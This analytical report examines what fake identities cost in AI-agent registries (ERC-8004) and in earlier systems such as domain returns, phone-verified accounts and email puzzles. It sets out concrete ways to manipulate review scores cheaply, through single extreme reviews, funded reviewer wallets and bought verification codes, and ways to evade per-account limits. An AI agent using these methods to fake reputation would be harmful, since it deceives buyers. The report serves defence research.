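Ruan and Zhang describe a pre-registered experiment (one whose plan is fixed in advance) for AgentCity, in which 50 to 1,000 agents share a limited pool of resources. Its stated aims are to test whether the agents divide up the work, make their own rules and stay aligned with their owners, and whether the system still works as it grows. These aims don't include measuring how cheating changes with the size of the stake.

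They also cite a 2025 experiment by Dante in which five language-model agents shared a resource. The agents used it with full efficiency when they could make agreements and punish violations, but failed when they could only talk. People in the original experiment did much better once they could communicate repeatedly and impose their own penalties. Penalties can therefore affect how simulated agents behave, although Dante's agents could not escape them by buying another name.

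A direct test would let one operator run several sellers, and would vary only the price of a new identity between runs. It would also need runs in which the prompt states one price and the market charges another. If cheating followed the stated price even after the agents had seen what they paid, the experiment would be measuring their response to the prompt.

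## Agent registries that require no deposit

Registries built on the ERC-8004 standard give AI agents an identity without a registry fee or deposit, so the operator pays only the blockchain's transaction fee. Every registration and review is public, so researchers can see how operators use almost free identities in a running market.

### What ERC-8004 records

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) defines three registries, for identity, reputation and validation. Its first draft appeared in August 2025, and its contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

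The identity registry gives each agent a number and records which wallet (an account on the blockchain) owns it. The owner can link the number to a registration file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where other programs can reach it, but this link is optional. Owners can also transfer an identity to another wallet. Reviews stay with the agent's number, so whoever buys an identity also gets its past reviews.

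The reputation registry stores reviews, each a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime" or "trust". The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by a validator who reruns the job with money at stake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no validation registry in operation on the three blockchains it studied up to 13 May 2026. The standard itself sets no stake. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, leaves slashing to whoever runs the checks. In a forum thread, *ERC-8004*, the builders of AgentChain claim to run a validation service in which workers lock up collateral and lose it if someone successfully disputes their result.

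In both drafts, a customer could review an agent only if the agent had authorised the review when it accepted the task. The later draft also limited scores to between 0 and 100. According to Xiong and colleagues, the contracts in use have neither restriction. Any wallet can review any agent without registering, posting a stake or buying anything, and scores can range from $-10^{38}$ to $10^{38}$. The contract rejects only reviews from the agent's owner and from wallets that the owner has authorised to manage it.

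The old authorisation rule would have made it harder for strangers to ruin an honest agent's score, but it would not have prevented fake praise, because an operator could authorise its own reviewers.

In the standard's later draft, Ethereum warned that Sybil attacks were still possible, and expected other developers to build reputation systems on the public data. De Rossi and colleagues had moved complex calculations off the blockchain so that such services could use more sophisticated methods. The contract's averaging function also requires buyers to list which reviewers to count. A buyer who lists only trusted reviewers gets a score that extra identities can't raise, as with the personal scores in Cheng and Friedman's work. But the buyer has to know whom to trust, and Xiong and colleagues found that services for rating reviewers did not exist yet.

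### Who registered

Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations made up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and two blockchains with lower fees, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Registered in batches | 48.3% | Under 0.1% | 7.8% |
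| Identities owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Gini coefficient of ownership (0 means equal shares) | 0.733 | 0.134 | 0.708 |

Only about 12,000 identities, or 7 per cent, had a valid file that listed a service. The paper's abstract describes these services as live, but the count includes every service that owners listed, whether or not it worked. Xiong and colleagues found that less than 1 per cent of identities had both a fairly complete file and an owner who had done something with the identity after setting it up, such as updating its file or answering a review.

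On Ethereum, operators registered more than 13,000 identities on the first day. They used 446 batch transactions to create 15,607 identities, with up to 182 in a single transaction. Some large owners were platforms that registered agents for other people. For example, a wallet associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 to different wallets. Xiong and colleagues examined the 50 wallets on each chain that received the most new identities, and linked a fifth of those identities to seven such platforms.

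Ownership looks much more equal on BNB Smart Chain, but the figures count wallets, not people. One description, of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appears on 49,187 identities, almost all on that chain. A platform may have given one identity to each of many users, or a single operator may have used thousands of wallets. It isn't possible to tell which from the ownership figures.

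Moltbook's records of human owners showed an average of 88 agents per person. Registration counts are therefore a poor measure of how many independent operators a free registry has.

ERC-8004 registries have continued to grow. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 reviews on 3 August, but across 26 blockchains rather than three. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara also found many registrations but little activity behind them.

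### What it costs to change a score

Xiong and colleagues recorded transaction fees for registrations but published figures only for reviews. The median review cost $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Registering an identity probably costs a similar amount, or somewhat more if the owner stores the whole registration file on the blockchain.

If a buyer takes the plain average of all reviews, one review is enough to move an agent's score to any value. For an agent with $n$ reviews and an average of $m$, an attacker who wants an average of $\tau$ submits the score

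$$v = (n+1)\,\tau - n\,m.$$

The agent with the most reviews had 1,552, with an average score of 99.9. A single review of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

Limiting scores to 100 makes the attack harder, but not by much. To raise the average to 90, the attacker then needs

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n\,(90-m)}{10} \right\rceil$$

reviews with the top score. An agent with ten reviews and an average of 80 needs ten more, which cost under 3 cents on Base. The median agent needed only one, and 68 to 88 per cent of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer. These figures cover only reviews whose labels appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100.

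To estimate how much money depends on these scores, Xiong and colleagues measured the payments that agents on Base received. The median was $0.70 per agent, or 259 times the cost of a review. The mean was $16.74, so a few agents received most of the money. These figures cover only agents with at least one payment the researchers could trace. They leave out payments made through escrow or to wallets shared by several agents, so the true amounts may be higher.

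An agent's past revenue does not measure what it would gain from a better score. Still, a dishonest seller on Base can recover the cost of a review several times over by taking just one extra one-cent order and never fulfilling it.

These low revenues also make it hard to price identities. The 10-dollar entry fee used in earlier examples would be 14 times what the median paid agent on Base received in about 14 weeks. A 10-dollar bond would be less of a burden, although the operator would need the full amount in advance. Locking it up for three months would forgo 12.5 cents at a 5 per cent annual return, or 18 per cent of that agent's revenue.

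### How the study identified fake reviewers

An operator can get around the ban on reviewing its own agent by using another wallet. That wallet needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay transaction fees, and the transfer that supplies it is public. Xiong and colleagues trace each wallet back through its first funder, the wallet that first sent it currency. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, both B and C trace back to A. They flag reviewers as possible Sybils if their wallets trace back to the same source, including across blockchains.

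| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Reviewed agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewed agents left with no reviews after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The last row comes from the paper's detailed results. The abstract gives slightly different shares, of 15.5, 72.3 and 89.4 per cent.

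Some of the groups look clearly automated. On BNB Smart Chain, one wallet funded 20 reviewers, who wrote about three-quarters of all reviews there. They gave a score of 70 in 73 per cent of their reviews. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. At the median fee, all 800 reviews cost about 2 dollars in total.

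On each chain, at least 98.7 per cent of reviews had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task to show that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. During the study period, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base sent any payment of the type that agents commonly use.

### Honest reviewers and other false positives

A shared first funder doesn't prove that two wallets have the same operator. A platform that sent new users a little currency to cover transaction fees would be the first funder of many honest reviewers. Exchanges also often pay withdrawals from a shared wallet. Unless the researchers removed such wallets, strangers who used the same exchange would end up in one group. Tracing funds back through several wallets makes accidental links more likely. Xiong and colleagues call the groups "candidate" campaigns in the body of the paper, but the abstract refers to "coordinated Sybil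 behavior".

The reviews that include proof of payment are another reason for caution. The rule flagged 92.6 per cent of the 770 such reviews on Base, the same share as among reviews without any evidence. Yet 669 of these proofs contain a payment code that matches a real transaction, and 668 of those payments went to the same escrow service. The flagged reviewers may be real customers whose wallets got their first currency from a common source, or they may be operators who paid themselves or copied the codes from other people's payments. The contract doesn't check the proofs, so it is unclear from the data which explanation is right.

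Removing the flagged reviews also had mixed effects on scores. Among agents that still had other reviews, scores fell by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if operators had bought praise, but rose by a median of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed on Base. Flagged reviewers on Base had also reviewed 98.5 per cent of the reviewed agents that had no registration file, although such agents advertise nothing to buy. Many of these reviews may come from automated rating services or from scripts that review everything in the registry, not from sellers trying to improve their own scores.

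The rule also misses some coordinated reviewers. It excludes wallets that got their first currency from a contract, so on its own it would not link the 80 wallets on Base. The researchers found that group by tracing the contract's payments back to the operator. The flagged shares are therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on the number of fake reviewers.

### Did higher transaction fees reduce abuse?

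Neither the three chains nor Moltbook required a deposit, so they can't show how many placeholders or fake reviewers a deposit would have prevented. The closest comparison is between transaction fees. A review on Ethereum cost about 20 times as much as one on Base, and flagged reviewers wrote 41 per cent of the reviews on Ethereum compared with 93 per cent on Base.

That is at most weak evidence that even a few cents discourage fake reviews. BNB Smart Chain had a smaller share of flagged reviewers than Ethereum, even though reviews there cost less than a tenth as much. Three chains are also too few to separate the effect of the fee from differences in users and platforms.

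Registrations don't show a simple effect of fees. Ethereum had the fewest identities but by far the most batch registrations. Operators can save on fees by registering many identities in one transaction, since they pay the fixed part of the fee only once. A fee per transaction therefore deters mass registration less than a fee per identity.

A deposit for registering an agent would also have done little to solve the review problem, because reviewers don't have to register. The operator of the 80 wallets could have posted deposits for its agents and still created the reviewers for free. If each reviewer had also paid a non-refundable fee of 1 dollar, the 800 reviews would have cost about 82 dollars instead of 2. Whether that would have deterred the operator depends on what the reviews were worth to it, which the public data don't show.

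### Making reviews more expensive

Xiong and colleagues don't recommend charging for identities. They consider it legitimate to reserve an identity before the agent is ready, and suggest a standard test for whether an agent is live. Search tools would hide identities that fail the test, and those identities would have no reputation.

They would instead make it more expensive to influence a score. A reviewer could post a stake and lose it if the review is successfully disputed, or a review could count for more if the reviewer had paid the agent more. They also recommend that every review refer to a verified payment or task. If that is impractical at first, the contract should at least record which reviews have such evidence.

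Proof of payment would work better against attacks on competitors than against fake praise. An operator that wanted to give a competitor a bad review would first have to buy something from it. But an operator praising its own agent would be paying itself, so it would lose only transaction fees and any platform commission.

*Anduin* tries to avoid this problem by counting payments only if they connect to sellers that the buyer's own network already trusts. It is the kind of outside service that the developers of ERC-8004 hoped for. Anduin's developers, at Circle Research, simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see, using 157 days of data on 66 million agent payments worth 6.1 million dollars. Manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent in total, and was about 23 times harder than with a common method that recommends sellers based on similar buyers'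 choices. Real attackers may find cheaper methods than the simulated ones.

Several of the other recommendations would require no payment. Xiong and colleagues suggest replacing the average with a median, so that one extreme score has little effect, and limiting scores to a fixed range for each label. They would also limit how much each reviewer can contribute, since one wallet on Base had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times. A median alone doesn't stop Sybils, because an operator with enough wallets can supply more than half of the reviews.

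One recommended defence against the use of multiple wallets is to group reviewers by shared funding or verified identity and limit each group's influence. The ban on reviewing one's own agent would then cover every wallet in the owner's funding group. Operators who know the rule could evade it by funding each wallet from a different source. The rule would also make honest customers whose wallets are funded through the same platform share one limit.

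Xiong and colleagues haven't tested these proposals. They sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper after receiving comments, but they don't report any resulting change to the contracts. Some developers have already made their own changes. Nuwa, for example, modified the contracts to keep scores between 0 and 100, and Helixa calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the plain average. Each change helps only buyers who use that developer's version.

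## Fees, phone checks and computing puzzles against mass-created accounts

Domain sellers, websites and email researchers have more experience with small charges than the ERC-8004 registries do. To deter people who create names, accounts or messages in bulk, they have tried or calculated prices from a fraction of a cent to about ten dollars each. Most of this evidence predates AI agents, but an operator who registers agents by script has to weigh the price in much the same way.

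### A refund that made domain names free

Until the middle of 2008, anyone who registered an internet domain name could return it within five days for a full refund. Speculators registered names in bulk, kept the ones that drew enough visitors to earn advertising money, and returned the rest, a practice called "domain tasting". According to ICANN's *The End of Domain Tasting*, registrars (the companies that sell names to the public) returned 17.7 million names in June 2008. Of these, 15.7 million were .com names, while the net number of new .com names was only 2.1 million.

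The refund worked like a bond with a five-day lock-up, so tasters could use the same money for a new batch of names about six times a month. If every returned name cost 6.75 dollars and stayed registered for the full five days, all the tasters together needed about 20 million dollars in deposits. At 5 per cent a year, they gave up half a cent in returns per name.

ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, then made bulk returns expensive. Each month, a registrar could still return a tenth of its net new registrations for free, or 50 names if that was more. From July 2008, each return above this allowance cost 20 cents. From April 2009, it cost at least 6.75 dollars for most domain endings. A registrar that registered 1,000 names in a month and returned 300 had 700 net new registrations, so 70 of its returns were free. The other 230 cost 46 dollars under the first rule and at least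 1,552.50 dollars under the second.

| Month | Charge per excess return | Names returned, all endings | Names returned, .com |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | None | 17,668,750 | 15,738,292 |
| July 2008 | $0.20 | 2,785,605 | 2,483,953 |
| April 2009 | $6.75 or more | 58,218 | 37,519 |

Within a month, the 20-cent fee cut domain-name returns by 84 per cent, and the higher charge removed nearly all the rest. The charges seem to have had little effect on ordinary buyers, since .com still gained 2.1 million names in April 2009. ICANN (2010) described the results as sustained.

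Some of the tasting moved to domains where the higher charge came later. The operators of .mobi and .asia had an extra month to introduce it, and returns of .mobi names rose from 587 in July 2008 to 5,007 in April 2009, an increase ICANN attributes to the delay. But those few thousand extra returns are very few compared with the millions that disappeared elsewhere.

This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group. Tasters also knew that the stricter rule was coming, so a few may have left early. Still, it is hard to think of another reason why returns would fall by 15 million in one month. Most tasted names must have been worth less than 20 cents to try. Tasters couldn't easily avoid the charge, because ICANN counted returns per registrar. Spreading the names over a hundred customer accounts didn't help, and each new registrar has to qualify with ICANN first.

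### Phishing names and the price of registration

Some domain names are worth much more than 20 cents to phishers, who set up fake login pages to steal passwords. They constantly need new names because browsers and email services soon block the old ones. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), an ICANN-funded study, examined whether phishers prefer cheap names.

One study collected 534,000 reported phishing addresses from August 2023 to January 2024 and looked for domain names that phishers had registered themselves. To exclude hacked websites, it kept only domains that were less than 90 days old when reported and that a registrar or registry took down within a month. Of the 14,474 such domains with price data, sold by 31 registrars, nearly half cost 2 dollars or less.

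Their first model predicts the number of phishing names for each combination of registrar and domain ending, such as .com names from GoDaddy. It covers 1,066 combinations and has the form

$$\text{expected number} = e^{\,b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{14}x_{14}},$$

where each $x$ is a feature such as the price or a free service. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the expected number by $e^b$.

| Feature | Difference in phishing names |
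|---|---|
| Price lower by 1 dollar | About 7% more |
| Discount larger by 1 dollar | 49% more |
| Software can register names or open accounts (an API) | 401% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% fewer |
| Email or phone check before purchase | 70% fewer |
| Free security certificate | 81% fewer |

The abstract's statement that "each dollar reduction in registration fees corresponds to a 49% increase" in malicious names refers to advertised discounts. The effect of the price itself is about a seventh as large. The discount figure also can't hold across the whole range of the data, because some discounts exceed 12 dollars and a 10-dollar discount would already imply 55 times as many phishing names.

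These results are correlations. A free certificate makes a fake login page look more trustworthy, so it should attract phishers if it has any effect. The result for free certificates more likely reflects other differences between registrars that offer them and those that don't, which the model doesn't capture.

Cheap names also attract honest buyers, but the first model counts phishing names without adjusting for how many names a registrar sells. Nosyk and colleagues therefore built a second model, which compares the phishing names with about 15,400 ordinary ones. In it, the registration price made no statistically significant difference to whether a name was malicious. A 10-dollar discount raised the odds that a name was malicious by about 14 per cent, and restrictions on who may register lowered them by 19 per cent.

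The two models are compatible. A lower price may attract more phishers and more honest buyers in roughly equal proportion, in which case a higher price would deter both. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) reports an average price of 4.71 dollars for phishing names and 8.62 dollars for ordinary ones, and concludes that malicious buyers are highly price-sensitive. The second model only weakly supports that conclusion, but it may hide part of the effect of price because it gives each registrar and each domain ending its own base rate of abuse. ICANN also cautions that the results don't prove causation, and that the data show what a registrar offered, not what the buyer used.

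China's .cn domain ending is the closest thing to an experiment with a higher price. Its registry raised the minimum price from about 15 cents to 10 dollars and began to require identity documents. Spammers then switched to other endings, according to an earlier study that Nosyk and colleagues cite. Because the registry made both changes, we can't attribute the switch to the price alone. The improvement may not have lasted, since ICANN still counts .cn among the most abused endings.

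Some phishers seem undeterred by high prices. One paid 69 dollars for the domain usps.bar, and Nosyk and colleagues suggest that buyers of such names may use stolen credit cards. Even a high fee costs an attacker very little when it is charged to someone else's card.

Customers can also get around per-customer limits by opening more accounts. For 4,423 of the phishing names, the discount covered only one name per customer. Four registrars let software open accounts, so a phisher there could create a new "customer" for each name and get the discount every time. An operator of AI agents could do the same to keep paying a low introductory fee.

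### What a verified phone number costs

Most websites charge nothing for an account. Many instead ask for a phone number, text it a code, and open the account once the user enters the code. The price of a fake account then depends on what it costs to receive the code.

Phone checks made accounts more expensive at first. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a set of slides about Google accounts by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, put the price of paying workers to solve CAPTCHAs (tests meant to tell people from software) at 70 cents per thousand, and the price of an email account at half a cent. Phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times more. But sellers soon found free internet phone numbers. For the full study, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, the researchers bought 4,695 accounts and examined a random sample of 300,000 more. They found that sellers relied heavily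 on free internet phone numbers.

*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) reports that prices for verified accounts fell by 30 to 40 per cent while free phone numbers were in heavy use. Prices recovered after Google penalised registrations from the providers that sellers abused most. The timing is consistent with free numbers having lowered the price, but doesn't prove it.

Buyers could also avoid the phone check by hiring people. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who bought 2,290 YouTube accounts from online workers for 251.90 dollars, or 11 cents each. The client refused to pay for any account that required phone verification. Because a different person created each account, methods that look for one person behind many accounts would probably have missed them. People can also get around the check by using websites that publish text messages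 sent to shared phone numbers. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) reports that these numbers were used for thousands of fake-account messages a year in 2018 and millions a year by 2023.

The best current price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the market for verification codes on more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, describes the index. Its researchers identified 17 vendors and ranked them by web traffic. They automatically collect prices and stock levels from some of the largest. According to the index's *Methodology*, the average gives more weight to prices at which more verifications are available.

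| Country or platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 |
| Telegram, all countries | $0.89 |
| Amazon, all countries | $0.12 |
| X and Instagram, all countries | $0.10 |

These figures, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, cover the year to July 2025. Prices are high in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo identification. Prices also vary by platform. The Jerusalem Post reports that a US number costs about 3 dollars for WhatsApp but 8 cents for X. One of the researchers suggested that WhatsApp vets users more strictly, and WhatsApp said that it also checks technical signals and behaviour.

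A working account can cost more than the listed price of a verification code because some attempts fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90 per cent with another. If a code costs 10 cents and failures aren't refunded, a working account costs about 48 cents with the first vendor and 11 cents with the second. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms can often recognise and block virtual numbers, but numbers on physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers.

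Even so, these amounts are tiny. Researchers have found a network of 1,140 automated accounts on X that used generative AI to hold conversations. At 10 cents each, the codes for all of them would cost 114 dollars.

When prices are high in one country, buyers often turn to another. An account registered with a Russian number can post about an American election on Facebook, and few readers will notice. Telegram and WhatsApp show an account's phone number to other users, so anyone who wants to look local has to buy a local number. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp, with no such rise on Facebook or Instagram.

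Anton Dek, one of the researchers, thinks expensive SIM cards probably reduce malicious activity. That is plausible, but the index measures the price of codes, not how many fake accounts people run in each country. When Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications but kept selling those for other countries.

### How one phone number pays for many accounts

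A website that requires a phone number assumes that each account costs its owner a number. Sellers pay less than that because they use each number more than once. Maleki and colleagues call this identity amortization. Suppose a SIM card costs $K$, can verify $m$ accounts, and every account also costs $c$ for things that can't be shared, such as a CAPTCHA and an email address. The cost per account is then

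$$\frac{K}{m} + c \quad\text{instead of}\quad K + c.$$

With Google prices from 2013 and 2014, this calculation put the lowest cost of creating one account at about 14.6 cents, including 14 cents for a single verification code. A SIM card bought in bulk cost between 14 and 42 cents. If it verified five accounts, the cost per account fell to between 3.4 and 9 cents. The cheapest verified accounts sold for 8.5 cents, less than the cost of making just one.

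An estimate that assumes one phone number per account therefore overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. With the index's recent code prices and the old SIM prices, the factor is 3 to 4.3 for the United States and 1.2 to 3.1 for the United Kingdom. The assumption of five accounts per SIM card comes from observed abuse, but some cards may have verified more.

Maleki and colleagues also compared ways to raise the attacker's cost. In the table, the attacker creates 60 accounts with 42-cent SIM cards, and an honest user buys one code for 14 cents.

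| Change | Added cost for the attacker | Added cost for the honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Codes cost 1 cent more | None | 1 cent |
| SIM cards cost 1 cent more | 12 cents | None |
| Every account costs 1 cent more | 60 cents | 1 cent |
| No more than three accounts per number | $3.36 | None |

Making codes more expensive hurts only the honest user, because the attacker doesn't buy them. The limit on accounts per number works best in this example, but it burdens people the calculation leaves out, such as a family that shares one phone. Most honest users already own a number and don't buy codes, so their real costs are harder to compare with the attacker's.

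A limit on one website doesn't stop vendors from using the same SIM card on others. Dek says one card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the price of the card on popular apps, then sell codes for the others at a profit. At the average prices above, a vendor recovers the price of a 3-dollar card by selling one WhatsApp code, one Telegram code and eleven 10-cent codes. If several agent marketplaces accepted the same phone number or deposit as proof of identity, operators could spread its cost across them in the same way.

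Honest participants often have good reasons to share a resource too. Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses, limits how many relays (the computers that pass on its traffic) can run on one address. It raised the limit from two to eight in 2023 because addresses were scarce. Maleki and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wanted a quarter of the relays in one directory role needed 938 relays, and that the change cut the number of addresses required from 469 to 118. This made the attack 25 per cent cheaper if an address costs as much as running a relay, and 68 per cent cheaper if it costs 20 times as much. These figures come from a model and don't show that anyone attacked.

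### Computing puzzles for email

Dwork and Naor suggested in 1992 that sending an email should require computing time. Hashcash, the best-known version, uses a puzzle much like the one in Douceur's resource test, except that the sender's computer generates it. The computer hashes a string containing the recipient's address, the time and a number, changing the number until the hash starts with enough zero bits. If 20 are required, this takes about a million tries on average.

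The receiving computer checks the hash and confirms that the address is right, the time is recent and nobody has used the solution before. Each solution therefore works for only one message to one person, so a spammer with a million recipients has to solve a million puzzles.

Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. A spammer's computer cost about 1 dollar a day, including electricity and the internet connection, and the going rate for spam was about 0.005 cents per message. The computer therefore had to send 20,000 messages a day to cover its cost. To stop it from sending that many, a puzzle has to take at least

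$$\frac{86{,}400 \text{ seconds}}{20{,}000} = 4.3 \text{ seconds}.$$

But with less spam, the remaining spammers could charge more. They had once charged 0.1 cents per message, or about 33 dollars per sale if three recipients in 100,000 bought something. Sellers could afford this, since a mortgage lead was worth 50 dollars and a mobile phone contract 85. Spammers might also steal computing time from machines infected with viruses.

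| What the puzzle has to prevent | Messages per machine per day | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Spammers covering their costs at 0.005 cents per message | 20,000 | 4.3 seconds |
| Spammers also earning 1 dollar a day per machine | 40,000 | 2.2 seconds |
| The same earnings, at 0.1 cents per message | 2,000 | 43 seconds |
| More than one spam per 100 honest messages, with a million stolen machines | 250 | 346 seconds |

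The average honest computer sent about 60 messages a day, not counting mailing lists. At 346 seconds of computing per message, it would have to work for almost six hours a day. A limit of 2,000 messages a day is about 33 times that average, but spammers would buy fast computers while other people used what they had. Even with the puzzles then known to vary least between machines, the fastest computers were four times as quick as the slowest, which reduces the margin to a factor of about 8.

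Some legitimate users also send far more email than average. In an earlier version of the paper, Laurie and Clayton checked daily limits of 1,750 and 250 messages against the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The limits would have stopped 0.13 and 1.56 per cent of customers, respectively, from sending some of their legitimate mail. The equivalent hourly limits would have inconvenienced 1 and 13 per cent of legitimate users, because many people switched on their computers just before sending, whereas a spammer's machine can run all night.

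Later proposals tried to require puzzles only from suspicious senders. CircleID describes a scheme by Camp and Liu that combines puzzles with the reputation of the sending computer, since more than 95 per cent of computers that have just started sending mail are sending spam. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed puzzles only for messages that a spam filter has already flagged as suspicious. An honest sender whose message was wrongly flagged would then lose some computing time instead of the message. These schemes depend heavily on the filter or the reputation score, and they burden new honest senders the most.

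Honest users would solve a puzzle for registering an AI agent once per identity, not for every message, so it could be much harder than a per-message puzzle. But computing time is so cheap that the puzzle would have to be very long to deter mass registration. At the 2004 estimate of 1 dollar per machine per day, an hour-long puzzle costs 4 cents. To cost as much as a 10-dollar entry fee, it would have to run for ten days, and an honest newcomer with one computer would wait that long for a single identity.

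### An old phone against a data centre

When ordinary people have to solve the puzzle, the main problem is that some computers are much slower than others. In 2004, a calculation that took 10 seconds on a desktop computer could take more than an hour on a Palm Pilot, a pocket computer.

Some website owners have faced the same gap since 2025, when they began to use Anubis, a program that puts a puzzle in front of web pages to slow down AI crawlers. Suppose such a puzzle takes 65,536 tries on average (16 zero bits), an old phone manages 30,000 tries a second in its browser, and a processor core in a data centre manages 10 million. The phone's owner waits about two seconds, while the core finishes in less than a hundredth of a second. If the core costs 5 cents an hour, 1 dollar buys about 11 million solutions.

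If the puzzle were a hundred times harder, the crawler could still solve 110,000 of them per dollar, but the phone would need more than three and a half minutes to solve one. Sites can save visitors some trouble by remembering who has already solved the puzzle. But unless the site also limits how many pages each visitor can load, this helps the crawler more than it helps human readers, because the crawler can use one solution to load thousands of pages while a reader may want only two.

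A puzzle can still stop a crawler that doesn't run the programs on a web page, because such a crawler never sends a solution. This works however easy the puzzle is, but only until the crawler's developer adds code to run those programs. A fall in crawler traffic after a site installs a puzzle therefore isn't evidence that the computation required deterred anyone.

Attackers can get past puzzles that require a person by paying someone to solve them. According to *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), services that employ low-paid workers solve CAPTCHAs for 1 to 4 dollars per thousand. The attacker's software passes the test to a worker and sends back the answer, and the website cannot detect that it came from another computer. At those prices, a human check adds less than half a cent to the cost of an account. Ten seconds of an ordinary user's time on the same test is worth more than that at any normal wage.

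### Low-value abuse fell, high-value abuse moved

Domain tasters gave up when each returned name cost them 20 cents, but phishers keep buying names at several dollars each. Interisle estimates that malicious buyers made 10 to 20 per cent of new domain registrations in 2025. The charge matters less than what the attacker earns from each name. *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* (Horsfall, 2018) quotes Clayton making a similar point about computing puzzles, which he thought would only "freeze out low profit-margin spam".

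| Charge | What fell | Where the abuse went | Who else bore a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents, later 6.75 dollars or more, for excess domain returns | Returns, by 99.7% | A little to .mobi and .asia | Registrars whose honest returns exceeded the allowance |
| 10 dollars and identity documents for a .cn name | Spam names under .cn | Other domain endings | Every honest buyer of a .cn name |
| A phone number for each account | Probably the cheapest fake accounts | Free numbers, shared SIM cards and cheaper countries | People without a phone number, or with several accounts on one |
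| A puzzle for each email (calculated only) | Low-profit spam | Stolen computers | Up to 13% of legitimate senders |

In the domain return rule, the allowance protected most honest users and the registrar total prevented attackers from splitting their activity. An agent marketplace could copy the allowance by letting each newcomer register a few agents for free. Copying the total would be harder because the marketplace would have to know which agents belong to the same operator. Without that knowledge, every new account would get its own free allowance.

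ICANN may add a form of dues for domain buyers. Domain Incite reports that a proposed rule would keep new or untrusted accounts from registering names in bulk until they have shown basic trustworthiness. A working group would still have to decide what counts as trustworthy and how many names count as bulk. Phishers could get around the rule by opening accounts months in advance and buying a few harmless names with each, much as an operator can let spare agents age before using them to cheat.

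## Who decides that a stake is forfeited

ICANN could charge for returned domain names without a judge, because each registry's records showed how many names a registrar had returned. Confiscating a stake for misconduct is harder, because someone has to establish that the misconduct took place and that a particular identity was responsible. If nobody can, even a large stake won't deter misconduct. Some networks confiscate stakes only for faults that signed messages prove. Designers of agent markets mostly propose a judge whom the parties name in advance, or a panel that decides after someone challenges the agent.

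### Contradictory signatures on Ethereum

Ethereum runs on the computers of validators, who propose blocks of transactions and vote on each other's blocks. Each validator deposits at least 32 ether (ETH, the network's currency), worth about 139,000 dollars in September 2025. *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a page on Ethereum's website, lists three faults that lead to slashing: signing two blocks for the same time slot, voting for two candidates for the same block, and casting a vote whose span of history encloses that of the validator's own earlier vote.

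In each case, two signed messages that contradict each other are enough evidence. Any program can check the signatures, and nobody has to judge the validator's motives. A single honest observer who has both messages can supply the evidence.

According to Figment's *Beyond the Basics*, the network first takes 1/4096 of the deposit, or about 0.008 ETH from a 32-ETH validator. It then removes the validator over 36 days, during which the validator loses about another 0.05 ETH for missing its duties. On day 18 the network adds a penalty that depends on how many others were at fault around the same time. eth2book's *Slashing* gives the formula as

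$$\min\left(B,\ \frac{3SB}{T}\right),$$

where $B$ is the validator's deposit, $S$ the total deposits of all validators slashed within 18 days before or after, and $T$ all the money staked on the network.

| Share of all stake at fault | Extra penalty for a 32-ETH validator |
|---|---|
| A single validator | 0.00009 ETH |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH |
| 5% | 4.8 ETH |
| 20% | 19.2 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH, the whole deposit |

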